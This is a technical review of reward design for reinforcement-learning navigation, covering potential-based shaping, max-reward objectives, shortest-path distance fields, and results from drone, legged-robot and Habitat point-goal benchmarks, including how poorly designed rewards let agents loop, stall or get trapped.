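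Potential-based rewards seem easier to tune in robotics than rewards given directly at each step. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping a set body height and holding its joints in a regular posture. They gave these rewards either directly or as potentials, and varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weight, but they sped up learning only slightly.

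The two forms also led to different gaits. With a target height of 0.60 m, the robot rewarded directly ran at a height of 0.596 m, and the one rewarded through potentials ran at 0.639 m. The direct reward kept the robot near the designer's guess, while the potential let it settle on a height that suited running. The task had no dead end, so this result is only about tuning. Jeon and colleagues also set γ to 1 in the shaping formula, but not in the learning algorithm, because training was more stable that way. This makes the shaping reward the plain change in potential, which loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

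### The forms compared in one experiment

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several of these rewards using the same learning algorithm, PPO, for each. Their wall and lava tasks, described earlier, come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 window of cells.

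The straight-line and shortest-path potentials were both scaled to −1 at the start. Another reward counted only reductions in straight-line distance. Including two variants described below, there were 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten per condition. The main comparisons and statistical tests were registered before the runs. The table gives the success rate averaged over training and, in brackets, how many of the ten runs never learned.

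| Task and view | Sparse reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Positive changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | – |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | – |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views (corrected p-values of 0.014 and 0.010). Its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

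The way the agents failed explains much of this. After about 100,000 training steps, the agent without shaping rarely died but often ran out of time, and 88% of those timeouts ended on the near side of the lava. With the larger view, 23% of test episodes timed out on the near side under the straight-line potential, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential. Exact shaping kept the right policy optimal, but with straight-line distance it did not help the agent find the opening.

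On the wall task with the larger view, the sparse reward already worked well, leaving little room for improvement. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning compared with no shaping (p = 0.002). The shortest-path average was even lower because of the three runs that never learned, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The positive-only bonus fails because an agent can keep collecting it by moving in a loop. Over any closed loop, the increases and decreases in potential are equal, so a bonus that counts only increases equals half the sum of the absolute changes. In MiniGrid, stepping to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice, and earns up to 0.118. Repeating this forever is worth 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, while the task itself gives at most 1. With exact shaping, one such loop earns at most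 about 0.06, and repetition cannot build up a large return. Agents trained with the positive-only bonus looped in at least 99.7% of greedy test episodes. On the lava task they also had the lowest early death rate of any condition, 7.7%, presumably because pacing kept them away from the lava.

Exact shaping also gives the agent an immediate reward for dying. A step into lava ends the episode, so its shaping reward is −Φ(s), which credits the agent with the remaining distance. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line version gives 0.5 for dying and at most 0.12 for a good step. Over the whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards total 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent can respond to the immediate reward before it has learned about the goal. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of training episodes ended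 in lava under the sparse reward, 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the rates were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. One of the two variants lowered the potential of cells next to the lava, but this did not reduce the deaths. For a physical robot, these early failures could matter more than the final policy.

**Standing still.** The three failed shortest-path runs on the wall task pointed to another possible fault. The shaping payment splits into progress and a term that depends only on position:

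γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

With a negative potential, the last term gives the agent a small reward for being far from the goal, even when it is turning on the spot or bumping into a wall. At the starting distance, this reward is 0.01 per step. An agent that stays at that distance until the 324-step timeout collects 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 for a successful 20-step episode. The discounted return is still higher for success, but PPO learns partly from short stretches of an episode, and the software rescaled the rewards. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out earned more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than successful ones (2.11 to 2.14).

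Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so that reward cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that the *critic*, the network that estimates returns, may not be able to account for a potential based on the whole map when its input covers so little of the map. Reward rescaling is another possible cause.

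These results are good evidence that the form of the reward matters, but weaker evidence about severe traps. A single line across a 9 × 9 grid creates a dead end only a few cells deep, and agents trained with the sparse reward alone often solved both tasks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same default PPO settings for every reward. They computed the shortest-path potential from a map that the agent could not see, so some of its benefit may come from the extra information. The data on deaths and the shifted potential were exploratory.

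### Rewarding the best moment instead of the sum

All these rewards assume that the agent maximises a sum. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, have it maximise the best single reward of the episode, discounted by when it arrives:

max{r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …}.

Suppose the reward in the corridor is e^(−d) at each step and 1 at the goal. An agent that has reached the trap has already secured a reward of 0.135. It gains nothing more by staying and loses nothing by leaving, so the reward no longer holds it in the dead end.

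The agent still has no guidance across the plateau, because nothing improves on its best reward until it is almost at the goal. It needs some randomness to get that far. But removing the pull towards the dead end can help a great deal. In the random-walk model of the previous section, an unbiased walker reached the far corner thousands of times sooner than one strongly biased towards the dead end.

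To maximize its best reward, the agent has to know the best reward it has received so far. Veviurko and colleagues add this to the state as a number y, rescaled at each step to allow for discounting. Without it, learning can go wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent has just received 6 and can choose between an option that gives 12 or 0 with equal chance and one that gives 9 or 7 with equal chance. The first has an expected best reward of 9, because the agent's best reward is still 6 if it gets 0. The second has an expected best reward of 8. An earlier method compared the 6 with the average reward of each option, 6 and 8, and so wrongly chose the second.

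Veviurko and colleagues tested max-reward versions of PPO and TD3 in two mazes where the agent controls a rolling ball. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and did not end when the ball reached the goal. The sparse reward gave inconsistent results. The straight-line reward, e^(−d) at every step, created local optima, and its success depended heavily on the maze layout. A reward based on shortest-path distance worked better overall. Max-reward learning therefore still requires choosing a suitable distance.

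Veviurko and colleagues then gave the shortest-path reward only in every second, third or fourth cell along the way. As the gaps widened, the standard algorithms more often settled in a rewarded cell short of the goal, while the max-reward versions kept working. They give two reasons: a max-reward agent has no incentive to stay in a local optimum, and it relies less on its own changing estimates of future reward. A test in a five-state chain supports the second reason, because max-reward learning found the best policy sooner when updates from the final transition were often missing.

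The method also worked on two simulated robot-arm tasks, Fetch Push and Fetch Slide, where the arm must move a puck to a target. The reward at each step was minus the straight-line distance from the puck to the target. Max-reward TD3 learned both tasks, while standard TD3 learned neither. Andrychowicz and colleagues had earlier tried both minus the distance and the change in distance as rewards on similar tasks, with and without hindsight relabelling, but none of the combinations worked. Veviurko and colleagues attribute their method's success on these tasks to its more stable estimates, so standard TD3 may have failed for reasons other than a trap.

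The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The max-reward agents used discount factors closer to 1 (0.995 instead of 0.99 for TD3, and 0.999 instead of 0.99 for PPO), and max-reward PPO collected twice as many steps between updates. Both changes could help with distant goals. But Veviurko and colleagues tuned the scale of the shortest-path reward on the standard algorithms, which should have given those algorithms an advantage.

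*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later broadened the idea by deriving learning rules for many ways of combining rewards, including the discounted maximum, the minimum and the mean. In control theory, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) similarly scores a path by its best moment. *MaxCode* (2026) applies max-reward learning to code optimisation and also gives the agent a record of the best result so far.

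This objective counts only the best reward in an episode. It suits code optimisation well, because a programmer can keep the fastest version and discard the rest, but a robot can't undo what it does after reaching its best position. If it passes over the target and then drives into a wall, its best reward is unchanged. Energy use and minor collisions also add up over an episode, so a designer who cares about them needs a separate penalty or constraint. If the robot has to stop at the target, the success test must require it to be stationary there.

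## Computing shortest-path distance when a map is available

A designer who has a map can replace straight-line distance with shortest-path distance. Before training, a program computes this distance from every free position to the goal and stores the results as a *distance field*. Walls then no longer trap the agent, because from any position with a route to the goal, some move reduces the distance.

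### Building the distance field

The simplest method is *breadth-first search* on a grid, the outward search used earlier to measure the folded corridor. It gives the goal cell the value 0, its free neighbours 1, their unvisited free neighbours 2, and so on. In the corridor, the start gets 18 and the dead end 22. A cell the search never reaches has no route to the goal, so episodes should not start there.

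If the reward is the reduction in distance, the agent earns the following amounts.

| Movement from the start | With straight-line distance | With shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the dead end | +0.87 | −1 |
| One step towards the far corner | −0.91 | +1 |
| All 4 steps into the dead end | +2.47 | −4 |
| All 6 steps to the far corner | −5.73 | +6 |

A step towards the dead end now gives negative reward, and every step along the real route gives positive reward. Shortest-path distance also fixes the reward that gives minus the distance at every step. With straight-line distance and a 40-step limit, that reward favoured the dead end. With shortest-path distance, staying in the dead end scores −874 and taking the route scores −152. No time limit or discount factor can reverse this order, because an agent on the shortest route is as close to the goal as it could be at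 every step. In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) used this form of reward, scaled to lie between −1 and 0, to train a simulated four-legged robot in seven maze layouts.

Breadth-first search counts moves, so it gives the right distance only if all moves have the same weight. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that more elaborate searches produce the same distances on such a grid. *Dijkstra's algorithm* allows the weights to differ. From the cells it has reached, it repeatedly takes the one with the lowest total weight, fixes that total, and checks whether going through this cell gives its neighbours a lower total. A diagonal move can then have a weight of √2, and a cell beside a wall can have a higher weight than one in the open. *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to plan for a drone. Travel at 0.3 m from an obstacle is weighted at three times its length,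 and the extra weight disappears at 0.8 m.

Routes on a grid can run only along its links, which overstates distances. With four links per cell, a diagonal line comes out 41% too long, and with eight links the error can still reach 8%. *Fast marching* reduces this error by treating distance as the arrival time T of a wave that spreads from the goal at speed F. The arrival time satisfies the Eikonal equation,

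|∇T| F = 1,

so T rises steeply where the wave is slow. The program accepts cells in order of arrival time, as Dijkstra's algorithm does, but computes each new value from neighbours in both directions at once. If these neighbours have times a and b and the cells are one unit wide, it solves (T − a)² + (T − b)² = 1/F². For the cell diagonally next to the goal, a = b = 1 and F = 1 give T = 1.71. The true distance is 1.41, and a four-link grid gives 2. A finer grid shrinks the remaining error.

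On rough ground the cost can also depend on the direction of travel. Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026), in *LEAP*, train a four-legged robot and set the cost per metre to

1 + 0.5 × (slope in the direction of travel)² + 10 × max(0, 0.575 − clearance)²,

where clearance is the distance in metres to the nearest place the robot must not enter. On flat ground at the very edge of such a place, a metre costs 4.3. Walking across a slope costs nothing extra, while going straight up or down it does. Their program updates all cells repeatedly until the values settle, which suits a graphics processor.

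A *navigation mesh* covers the walkable floor with convex polygons instead of cells. An agent can move in a straight line between any two points in a convex polygon, so the program only has to find a sequence of adjoining polygons and then shorten the path until it bends only at corners. One polygon may cover an empty hall that would take thousands of grid cells. Habitat, the indoor simulator mentioned earlier, uses such a mesh. The program usually computes the distance for each position as needed instead of looking it up in a stored field.

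### Fitting the field to a robot

These methods treat the robot as a point at its centre. To allow for its body, they also block every cell within the robot's radius of an obstacle before planning a path. Gökbakan and colleagues use a radius of 0.15 m, while Gao and colleagues use 0.3 m, the distance at which their simulator counts a collision.

This *inflation* can close a real gap if the grid is coarse. In a gap of width w, the centre of a robot of radius r has a strip w − 2r wide to move in. A grid with spacing h is certain to have a cell centre in that strip only if w − 2r is at least h. With a radius and a spacing of 0.3 m each, as in Gao and colleagues' planner, the gap must be at least 0.9 m wide to guarantee this, and wider if the map thickens the walls.

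A robot may need several steps to cross one cell. If the reward used the value of the nearest cell, it would stay at zero for most of these steps and then jump. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weighted average of the surrounding cells (eight in three dimensions). The average has to leave out blocked cells, as well as free cells on the far side of a thin wall. Suppose the corridor's wall were so thin that the dead end and the goal were adjacent cells, with values of 22 and 0. Averaging across the wall would give an agent pressed against it, a quarter of the way from the dead end's centre to the goal's, a value of 16.5, and the reward would again trap the agent in the dead end.

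Zhang and colleagues also limit each step's reward to between −C and C, so that a sudden jump in the field cannot destabilise training. The limit should be larger than the change in distance over an ordinary step. Their drone moves 9 cm per step at 9 m/s and 100 decisions per second. If the limit is too tight, an agent may be able to earn reward by going in circles. For example, if it drops off a ledge and loses 10 units of progress in one step, but the limit reduces the penalty to 1, then climbing back in ten steps of one unit each earns 10, a net gain of 9 per loop. Gao and colleagues prevent this in the simulator by capping only the gains. In the imagined flights that their agent practises in a learned world model, they cap both gains and losses, at a limit that grows with the length of the step.

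### Results on drones

Zhang and colleagues trained a drone to fly through dense clutter with a depth camera. Their navigation reward is

r = λ · clamp(V(p) − V(p′), −C, C),

where V is the interpolated Dijkstra distance to the goal, p and p′ are the drone's positions before and after the step, and λ sets the scale. A thousand simulated drones practised in 16 scenes of trees and cylinders.

They compared three rewards. The first used straight-line distance, the second used Dijkstra distance instead, and the third added a penalty for approaching obstacles too fast. The penalty applies whenever ḃ + κb falls below zero, where b is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, ḃ is its rate of change, and κ is a constant. The drone can therefore approach a distant obstacle quickly but has to slow down as it gets near.

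The tests used eight unseen scenes containing leaning cylinders, frames and thin poles, with 50 flights per scene at each target speed. The table gives the percentage of successful flights.

| Reward | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 51.75 | 35.00 | 21.25 | 0 |
| Dijkstra distance | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| Dijkstra distance and obstacle penalty | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |

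The Dijkstra distance helped at every speed, and its advantage grew from about 10 percentage points at 3 m/s to about 44 at 9 m/s. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its guidance around U-shaped and similar traps. However, the table does not separate drones that got stuck from drones that crashed, and at 9 m/s a crash seems more likely. A drone that learned to head straight for the goal may meet more obstacles while flying too fast to avoid them.

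The obstacle penalty helped a lot at the two lower speeds but hurt slightly at the two higher ones. Zhang and colleagues then added a filter that corrects unsafe commands during flight, which raised the success rate to 100% at 5 m/s and 47.5% at 9 m/s. The complete system flew a real drone through a forest at up to 7.5 m/s.

Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, use the field differently in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. They compute a *time-of-arrival map* with fast marching once for each training environment, lowering the wave speed near obstacles so that the fastest route avoids tight openings. The drone's target direction is the one in which arrival time falls fastest, and a loss function penalises the gap between the target velocity and the drone's average velocity over two seconds. Their simulator is differentiable,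 so training can compute directly how each command affects the loss.

A second loss trains the drone to face the direction it is moving. Lee and colleagues did not test the map without this loss, because the map may direct the drone towards obstacles outside its camera's view.

In 1,350 simulated flights across 11 environments, the drone succeeded 86% of the time. The paper reports the drone's lead over the baselines as 34% in one place and 36% in another. A version trained to turn but without the map often ran out of time in concave spaces, which is good evidence that the map helped with dead ends. The physical drone made 20 outdoor flights covering 589 m, at up to 4 m/s, without a collision.

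Lee and colleagues prescribe a velocity at each position, whereas Zhang and colleagues reward only progress, which they say leaves the drone freer to manoeuvre. Neither paper compares the two designs experimentally.

### What the policy has to infer from its sensors

In both designs, only the training program uses the map, to compute the reward or loss. After training, the policy flies using its camera and an estimate of its own motion. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) describes the same arrangement for a navigation agent rewarded for the change in shortest-path distance, and reports that the agent failed completely without this reward term.

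The policy still has to infer from its sensors what the field contained. A robot facing the middle of a long wall may get the same camera image whether the gap is on the left or the right. If training includes both cases, the same turn is sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalized. The policy can at best look around, or pick a side and remember its choice. Lee and colleagues gave their network a memory, but the drone still had trouble backtracking, and every method they tested did poorly in a maze-like mine.

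Gao and colleagues measured how much memory a planner needs in such layouts. They built scenes with spirals, nested pockets and zigzag dead ends, and ran a conventional planner on 100 scenes of each type. The planner solved at most 49% of the scenes of any type when it kept only the last 3.2 seconds of observations. It solved every scene when it kept everything it had scanned.

Their own drone starts without a map and builds one from its depth camera as it flies. It treats unseen cells as passable and recomputes the distance field every ten steps and whenever it discovers an obstacle. They compared it with AirDreamer, an existing agent rewarded for straight-line progress. In just over half of AirDreamer's timeouts, the drone had covered more than 20% of the straight-line distance to the goal but less than 20% of the shortest-path distance, as would happen if it were trapped. On scenes with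 a detour ratio of 2 or more, AirDreamer succeeded in 22.9% of flights and the new agent in 94.2%.

The change of reward does not explain this gap. When Gao and colleagues gave AirDreamer the shortest-path reward and changed nothing else, its success over all scenes fell from 59.6% to 51.6%. Success rose to 90.3% only once the policy also received the map and practised on it in imagined flights. They suspect that the policy needs the map as input because each newly discovered wall changes the reward abruptly, and the policy could not otherwise detect the cause. Zhang and colleagues' field came from the complete map and never changed during a flight, which may be why their policy benefited from the field without receiving it as input.

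Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, found a similar result with a wheeled robot. They trained it with a laser scanner on a mixture of open spaces, mazes, irregular passages and tiled layouts. With a reward for straight-line progress, it succeeded on 91.5% of test maps overall but only 76.7% of mazes, where most failures were timeouts. In a second experiment, they rewarded progress towards a point half a metre ahead on a planned path. The baseline reached 90.2%, and a policy that also received the next 2.5 m of the path as input reached 98.9%. If the path-based reward also applied to the baseline, as their description implies, changing the reward alone made no clear difference. A policy that receives the path needs a planner and a map when it is deployed, so it loses the main convenience of using a map only in training.

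Gökbakan and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied what the robot could see. The robot didn't know the goal's location, and pits and broken bridges were visible only from certain angles. It reached the goal in 34.5% of episodes with a fixed, level camera, 74.2% with a camera that swept back and forth, and 92.7% with a camera it had learned to aim. A version that received the true terrain map reached 97.3%. Learning to aim the camera required no separate reward. Because the reward is the change in distance to the goal, the rewards for walking somewhere to look and coming back cancel out, and the robot loses only time.

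*REASAN* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also used a four-legged robot, but rewarded direction instead of distance. Dijkstra's algorithm gives a direction of travel for each cell. The robot earns 1 per step for a command within about 45° of that direction and loses 5 for one more than about 84° away. It also earns a bonus for each reduction in its distance to the goal, apparently measured in a straight line, with no penalty for retreat. At the robot's top speed and 50 decisions per second, this bonus is worth at most 1 per step, so walking into a dead end still loses about 4 per step.

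Within 2 m of the goal, however, the direction reward becomes a constant, and the robot earns a further 5 to 60 per step for being close. If a thin wall separates the robot from the goal, these bonuses could recreate the trap. Gökbakan and colleagues avoid this by requiring a shortest-path cost of less than 0.5 m for success, so a robot behind a wall does not count as having arrived.

Yuan and colleagues' robot reached the goal in 95.2% of runs in a simulated maze with dead ends. Their obstacle-avoidance policy alone reached it in 1.1%, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the Dijkstra directions. A real robot walked ten times between two points, one in a dead end, without hitting anything while a person moved unpredictably nearby.

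### Where shortest-path distance misleads

The shortest path runs close to corners, which is dangerous at speed. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² needs a turning radius of 0.9 m at 3 m/s and 8.1 m at 9 m/s. A field that depends only on position gives the drone the same guidance at a corner at both speeds. This may partly explain why success with the Dijkstra reward fell from 67.75% at 5 m/s to 43.75% at 9 m/s.

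Keeping the robot further from every obstacle is a crude remedy. Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed safety margin of 0.4 m, twice the original, with the speed-dependent penalty. At 5 m/s, the wider margin gave 87.08% success and the penalty 92.50%. The fixed margin even left the drone slightly closer to obstacles on average (0.89 m instead of 0.92 m). They explain that a wide margin closes off narrow corridors. A higher cost near walls, as in the planners of Lee and Gao and their colleagues, discourages tight passages but leaves them open when there is no other route.

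A car-like vehicle may be unable to follow the shortest path. A distance field computed over positions alone gives a car the same value whether it faces the exit or the back wall, although a car facing the wall may have to move forwards and backwards several times to turn round. Some of these movements increase the distance to the goal, so the reward penalises them and can create a new trap. The designer can instead compute the field over both positions and headings, and link only states that the vehicle can drive between. With headings 5° apart, this field has 72 times as many cells.

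Xiong, Chen and colleagues used no distance field for a car that had to escape from narrow dead ends. Their reward includes a reward for turning and the sum |v| + v cos θ, where v is the car's speed, negative in reverse, and θ is the angle between its heading and the direction to the goal. This sum is never negative, so the car can back away from the exit without a penalty. But the car also earns reward for driving back and forth, so they rely on a reward of 500 at the goal to make escaping worthwhile.

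Doors and people can make the field wrong after the program has computed it. Suppose the partition in the office has a second, more distant gap, and someone closes the door in the nearer one. The stored field still leads the robot to the door. From there, every move towards the other gap increases the stored distance, so the closed door becomes a trap. When moving obstacles periodically blocked passages in Yuan and colleagues' maze, the success rate fell from 95.2% to 68.2%, although some of the extra failures were collisions.

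Recomputing the field works when a door stays closed. In a simulated building with 16 rooms, Gao and colleagues' drone found its planned route blocked by closed doors three times, and each time the new field led it towards another door. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) keeps the path fixed but lets the robot leave it when a temporary obstacle blocks the way. The robot earns reward for progress along the path and has a separate objective of staying near it.

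Errors in the grid can be just as serious. Jestel and colleagues had to raise the minimum gap in two of their four map types, from 0.5 m to 0.7 m and 0.55 m, so the grid would have enough free cells for planning. Otherwise, the planner could have failed to find a route on maps the robot could cross. A grid can also show a gap that does not exist. If it misses the piece of wall between the corridor's dead end and the goal, the dead end's distance drops from 22 to 2 and the start's from 18 to 6, so the field leads the agent into the dead end.

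Where obstacles overhang, a two-dimensional map may block a space that a low robot could pass under, or show a clear route where a drone would hit a beam. Before training, the designer can catch many of these errors by simulating a robot with the real robot's size and steering, moving it toward lower computed distances from a sample of starting positions, and checking where it stops.

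## Shortest-path rewards in point-goal and object-goal benchmarks

Simulated homes and offices have become a standard place to test shortest-path rewards. The simulator has the complete floor plan, so it can compute the remaining distance after every action, while the agent has only its sensors. The reward works almost perfectly when the agent knows the coordinates of its goal. Researchers disagree about whether the reward should include this distance when the agent must first find an object.

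### The point-goal task

*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian et al., 2019) introduced a simulator that runs on 3D scans of real buildings, and used it to specify *point-goal navigation* in detail. The agent starts at a random position in a building it has never seen and receives the goal as coordinates relative to itself, such as 5 m north and 10 m east. It has no map. Its body is a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall. Depending on the experiment, it has a colour camera, a depth camera, both or neither. An idealised GPS and compass always give its exact position and heading. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 10°, or stop.

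An episode succeeds if the agent chooses to stop within 0.2 m of the goal, and it fails if the agent hasn't stopped after 500 actions. Savva and colleagues measure the 0.2 m along the shortest path, so stopping across a thin wall from the goal doesn't count.

The usual score is *SPL*, short for success weighted by path length. For one episode it is

SPL = S · l / max(p, l),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest path and p is the distance the agent travelled. Suppose the goal is 10 m away and the agent first walks 3 m into the wrong room and back. It travels 16 m, so it scores 10/16, or about 0.63. If it never leaves the wrong room, it scores 0. The benchmark reports the average over all episodes.

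*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists several weaknesses of SPL. An agent that walks 30 m and stops just outside the allowed radius scores 0, the same as one that never moves. SPL does not penalize turning on the spot. Long routes also leave more room for error than short ones, so SPL values from different sets of episodes are not comparable. The first weakness matters most for finding traps, because SPL does not show where the failed episodes ended.

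Many randomly drawn episodes are too easy to test whether an agent can get around obstacles. In the Gibson set of scanned buildings, 37% had a detour ratio between 1 and 1.1, so the route was almost a straight line. Savva and colleagues rejected most of these, cutting their share to 10%, and found that every score looked inflated without this filter.

They also tested a *goal follower*, a hand-written agent that turns towards the goal whenever it is more than 15° off course and otherwise walks forward. Its failures show how often reducing the straight-line distance is not enough. It succeeded in 23% of episodes in Gibson and 12% in Matterport3D, a set of larger buildings. Its SPL equalled its success rate in both, so it essentially succeeded only where the direct route was open. Most episodes therefore contain an obstacle that a learning agent with a straight-line reward would have to learn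 to get around, though these results don't prove that such an agent would get stuck in the same places.

### The standard reward

Savva and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on the reward

r_t = d_{t−1} − d_t + λ,

where d is the shortest-path distance to the goal in metres and λ = −0.01 is a small penalty for each action. The agent also receives a bonus of s = 10 when it reaches the goal. In the 10 m example, a direct trip might take 40 forward moves, 20 turns and a stop. Ignoring discounting, it earns 10 for the distance covered and 10 for arriving, minus 0.61 for the time, a total of about 19.4.

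The trip into the wrong room hardly changes this total. The agent regains the 3 m of lost progress on the way out, so it loses only 0.6, the time penalty for 24 forward moves and 36 turns. SPL penalizes such detours much more heavily and falls from 1 to 0.63.

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) narrowed this gap by replacing the fixed bonus with 2.5 times the episode's SPL. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) returned to a fixed bonus, with a much smaller time penalty. In *Think before Go*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) still use the change in shortest-path distance, in a related task where a photograph specifies the target. They add a reward for turning towards the photographed view once the agent is within 1 m of the target. The table compares the constants and shows how much reward the agent loses for the wrong-room detour under each version, before discounting.

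| Reward | Bonus for success | Penalty per action | Loss from the 3 m detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savva and colleagues | 10 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Wijmans and colleagues | 2.5 × SPL | 0.01 | 1.54 |
| *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Li and colleagues | 5, plus 5 for facing the right way | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The last figure is lower than the first because Li and colleagues' agent turns 30° at a time and so needs fewer actions to turn around.

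Discounting also adds the hidden penalty of (1 − γ) times the distance to the goal at every step. Wijmans and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so at 10 m from the goal this penalty is 0.1 per action, ten times the explicit one. When the goal is known and distance is measured along the shortest path, the hidden penalty mainly pushes the agent to move faster along a route that is already correct.

### From a hard benchmark to a solved one

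Savva and colleagues trained each agent for 75 million steps, 15 times as many as earlier comparisons had used. Their best agent, which used only the depth camera, succeeded in 89% of Gibson test episodes with an SPL of 0.79. A conventional system that built a map and planned on it reached 62% and 0.51, but it was ahead of the trained agents at 5 million steps.

Wijmans and colleagues then spread PPO over 64 GPUs and trained for 2.5 billion steps in under three days. Their best agent reached a success rate of 99.7% on the validation buildings and 98.0% on the test buildings, with SPLs of 0.969 and 0.948. Its SPL was within about 5% of that of a planner that had the map, in buildings the agent had never seen, so it must have made few wrong turns. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned regularities in how people lay out homes and offices.

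Even a version without a camera succeeded in 97.3% of validation episodes, compared with 23% for the goal follower. It had only its position, the direction of the goal and a memory of what it had tried, which is little more than the goal follower had. Its SPL of 0.729 shows that it often took longer routes than necessary. Savva and colleagues had seen their own blind agents follow walls, which often requires moving away from the goal for a while. A straight-line reward would penalise those stretches, whereas a shortest-path reward penalises them only when the agent follows the wall the wrong way.

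The best agent was weakest where the detour ratio was high, but even there it usually reached the goal. On a set of longer routes, it strayed measurably from the shortest path in 54% of episodes and still succeeded in 99.0% of those, sometimes by backtracking out of a wrong turn. One remaining failure did look like a trap, at a spot in one building that the agent almost never left once it had entered. The scan was missing an entire wall there, so Wijmans and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's vision.

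Neither group trained a comparison agent with a straight-line distance reward. Their results show that a shortest-path reward is enough to solve the task with sufficient training, but not how much worse a straight-line reward would have been.

The agent relied heavily on exact localisation. When Wijmans and colleagues took away its GPS and compass and left only a colour camera, its SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. The organisers of the annual Habitat challenge then removed the GPS and compass from the task and added noise to the sensors and movements. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022), the 2020 winner had an SPL of 0.21 and a success rate of 28%. The 2021 winner reached 0.74 and 96%, when an agent with perfect localisation could reach only 0.76 and 99% under the same conditions. The organisers considered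 the task solved and discontinued the challenge.

Point-goal navigation now appears mainly as a component of harder tests. *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with tasks such as finding objects, following a person and answering questions about the building. Each of its 1,779 instructions contains at least two sub-tasks, and walking to given coordinates makes up 8% of the total. Current models often make progress on sub-tasks but frequently fail to complete the whole instruction. Sun and colleagues also recorded people steering the robot, because the shortest paths used in most earlier datasets leave out behaviour such as glancing into a room before deciding where to go.

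### What happens without the distance term

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* reports the most direct test of the distance term in point-goal navigation, in which the agent failed completely without it. The agent trained on 2,000 start-goal pairs in each of four Gibson buildings, and with the full reward it succeeded on 96.75% of new pairs in those buildings. The paper reports the failure in one sentence and gives no figures, so it's unclear whether the agent would have learned with more training or with a time penalty larger than 0.0001.

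The paper's explanation is that the time penalty should in principle encourage short routes, but the agent's estimates of future reward are too inaccurate for such a weak signal to guide it. A random agent also rarely earns the success bonus, because it has to choose to stop in the right place, and stopping too early ends the episode.

The same paper also reports on a second agent, trained without rewards to imitate shortest paths from the simulator's map. On the pairs it had practised, its SPL was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the agent trained with PPO. On new pairs and in new buildings the PPO agent did better, particularly in success rate. Doubling the number of demonstrations nearly closed the gap in SPL, but the imitator's success rate was still well below the PPO agent's. The paper suggests that PPO learns from pieces of failed trips, which it can recombine into new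 routes. The imitator was trained only on shortest paths, so it probably had little experience of recovering from a wrong turn.

### Why the reward is contested when the goal is an object

In *object-goal navigation*, the agent is given a type of object, such as "chair", and has to find one. Batra and colleagues recommend counting an episode as a success if the agent stops within 1 m of any chair, at a place from which it could see the chair by turning or tilting its camera. They measure the 1 m in a straight line, so the visibility condition rules out stopping behind a wall. SPL uses the shortest path to the nearest chair, even if the agent finds a different one.

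The simulator can still compute the distance to the nearest chair and reward the agent for reducing it, but the agent doesn't know where that chair is. At a junction between two identical doorways, it has the same problem as the robot facing a long wall with a gap somewhere out of view. If the chair is equally likely to be behind either doorway, the rewards for going left average to zero, and their variation only adds noise to learning.

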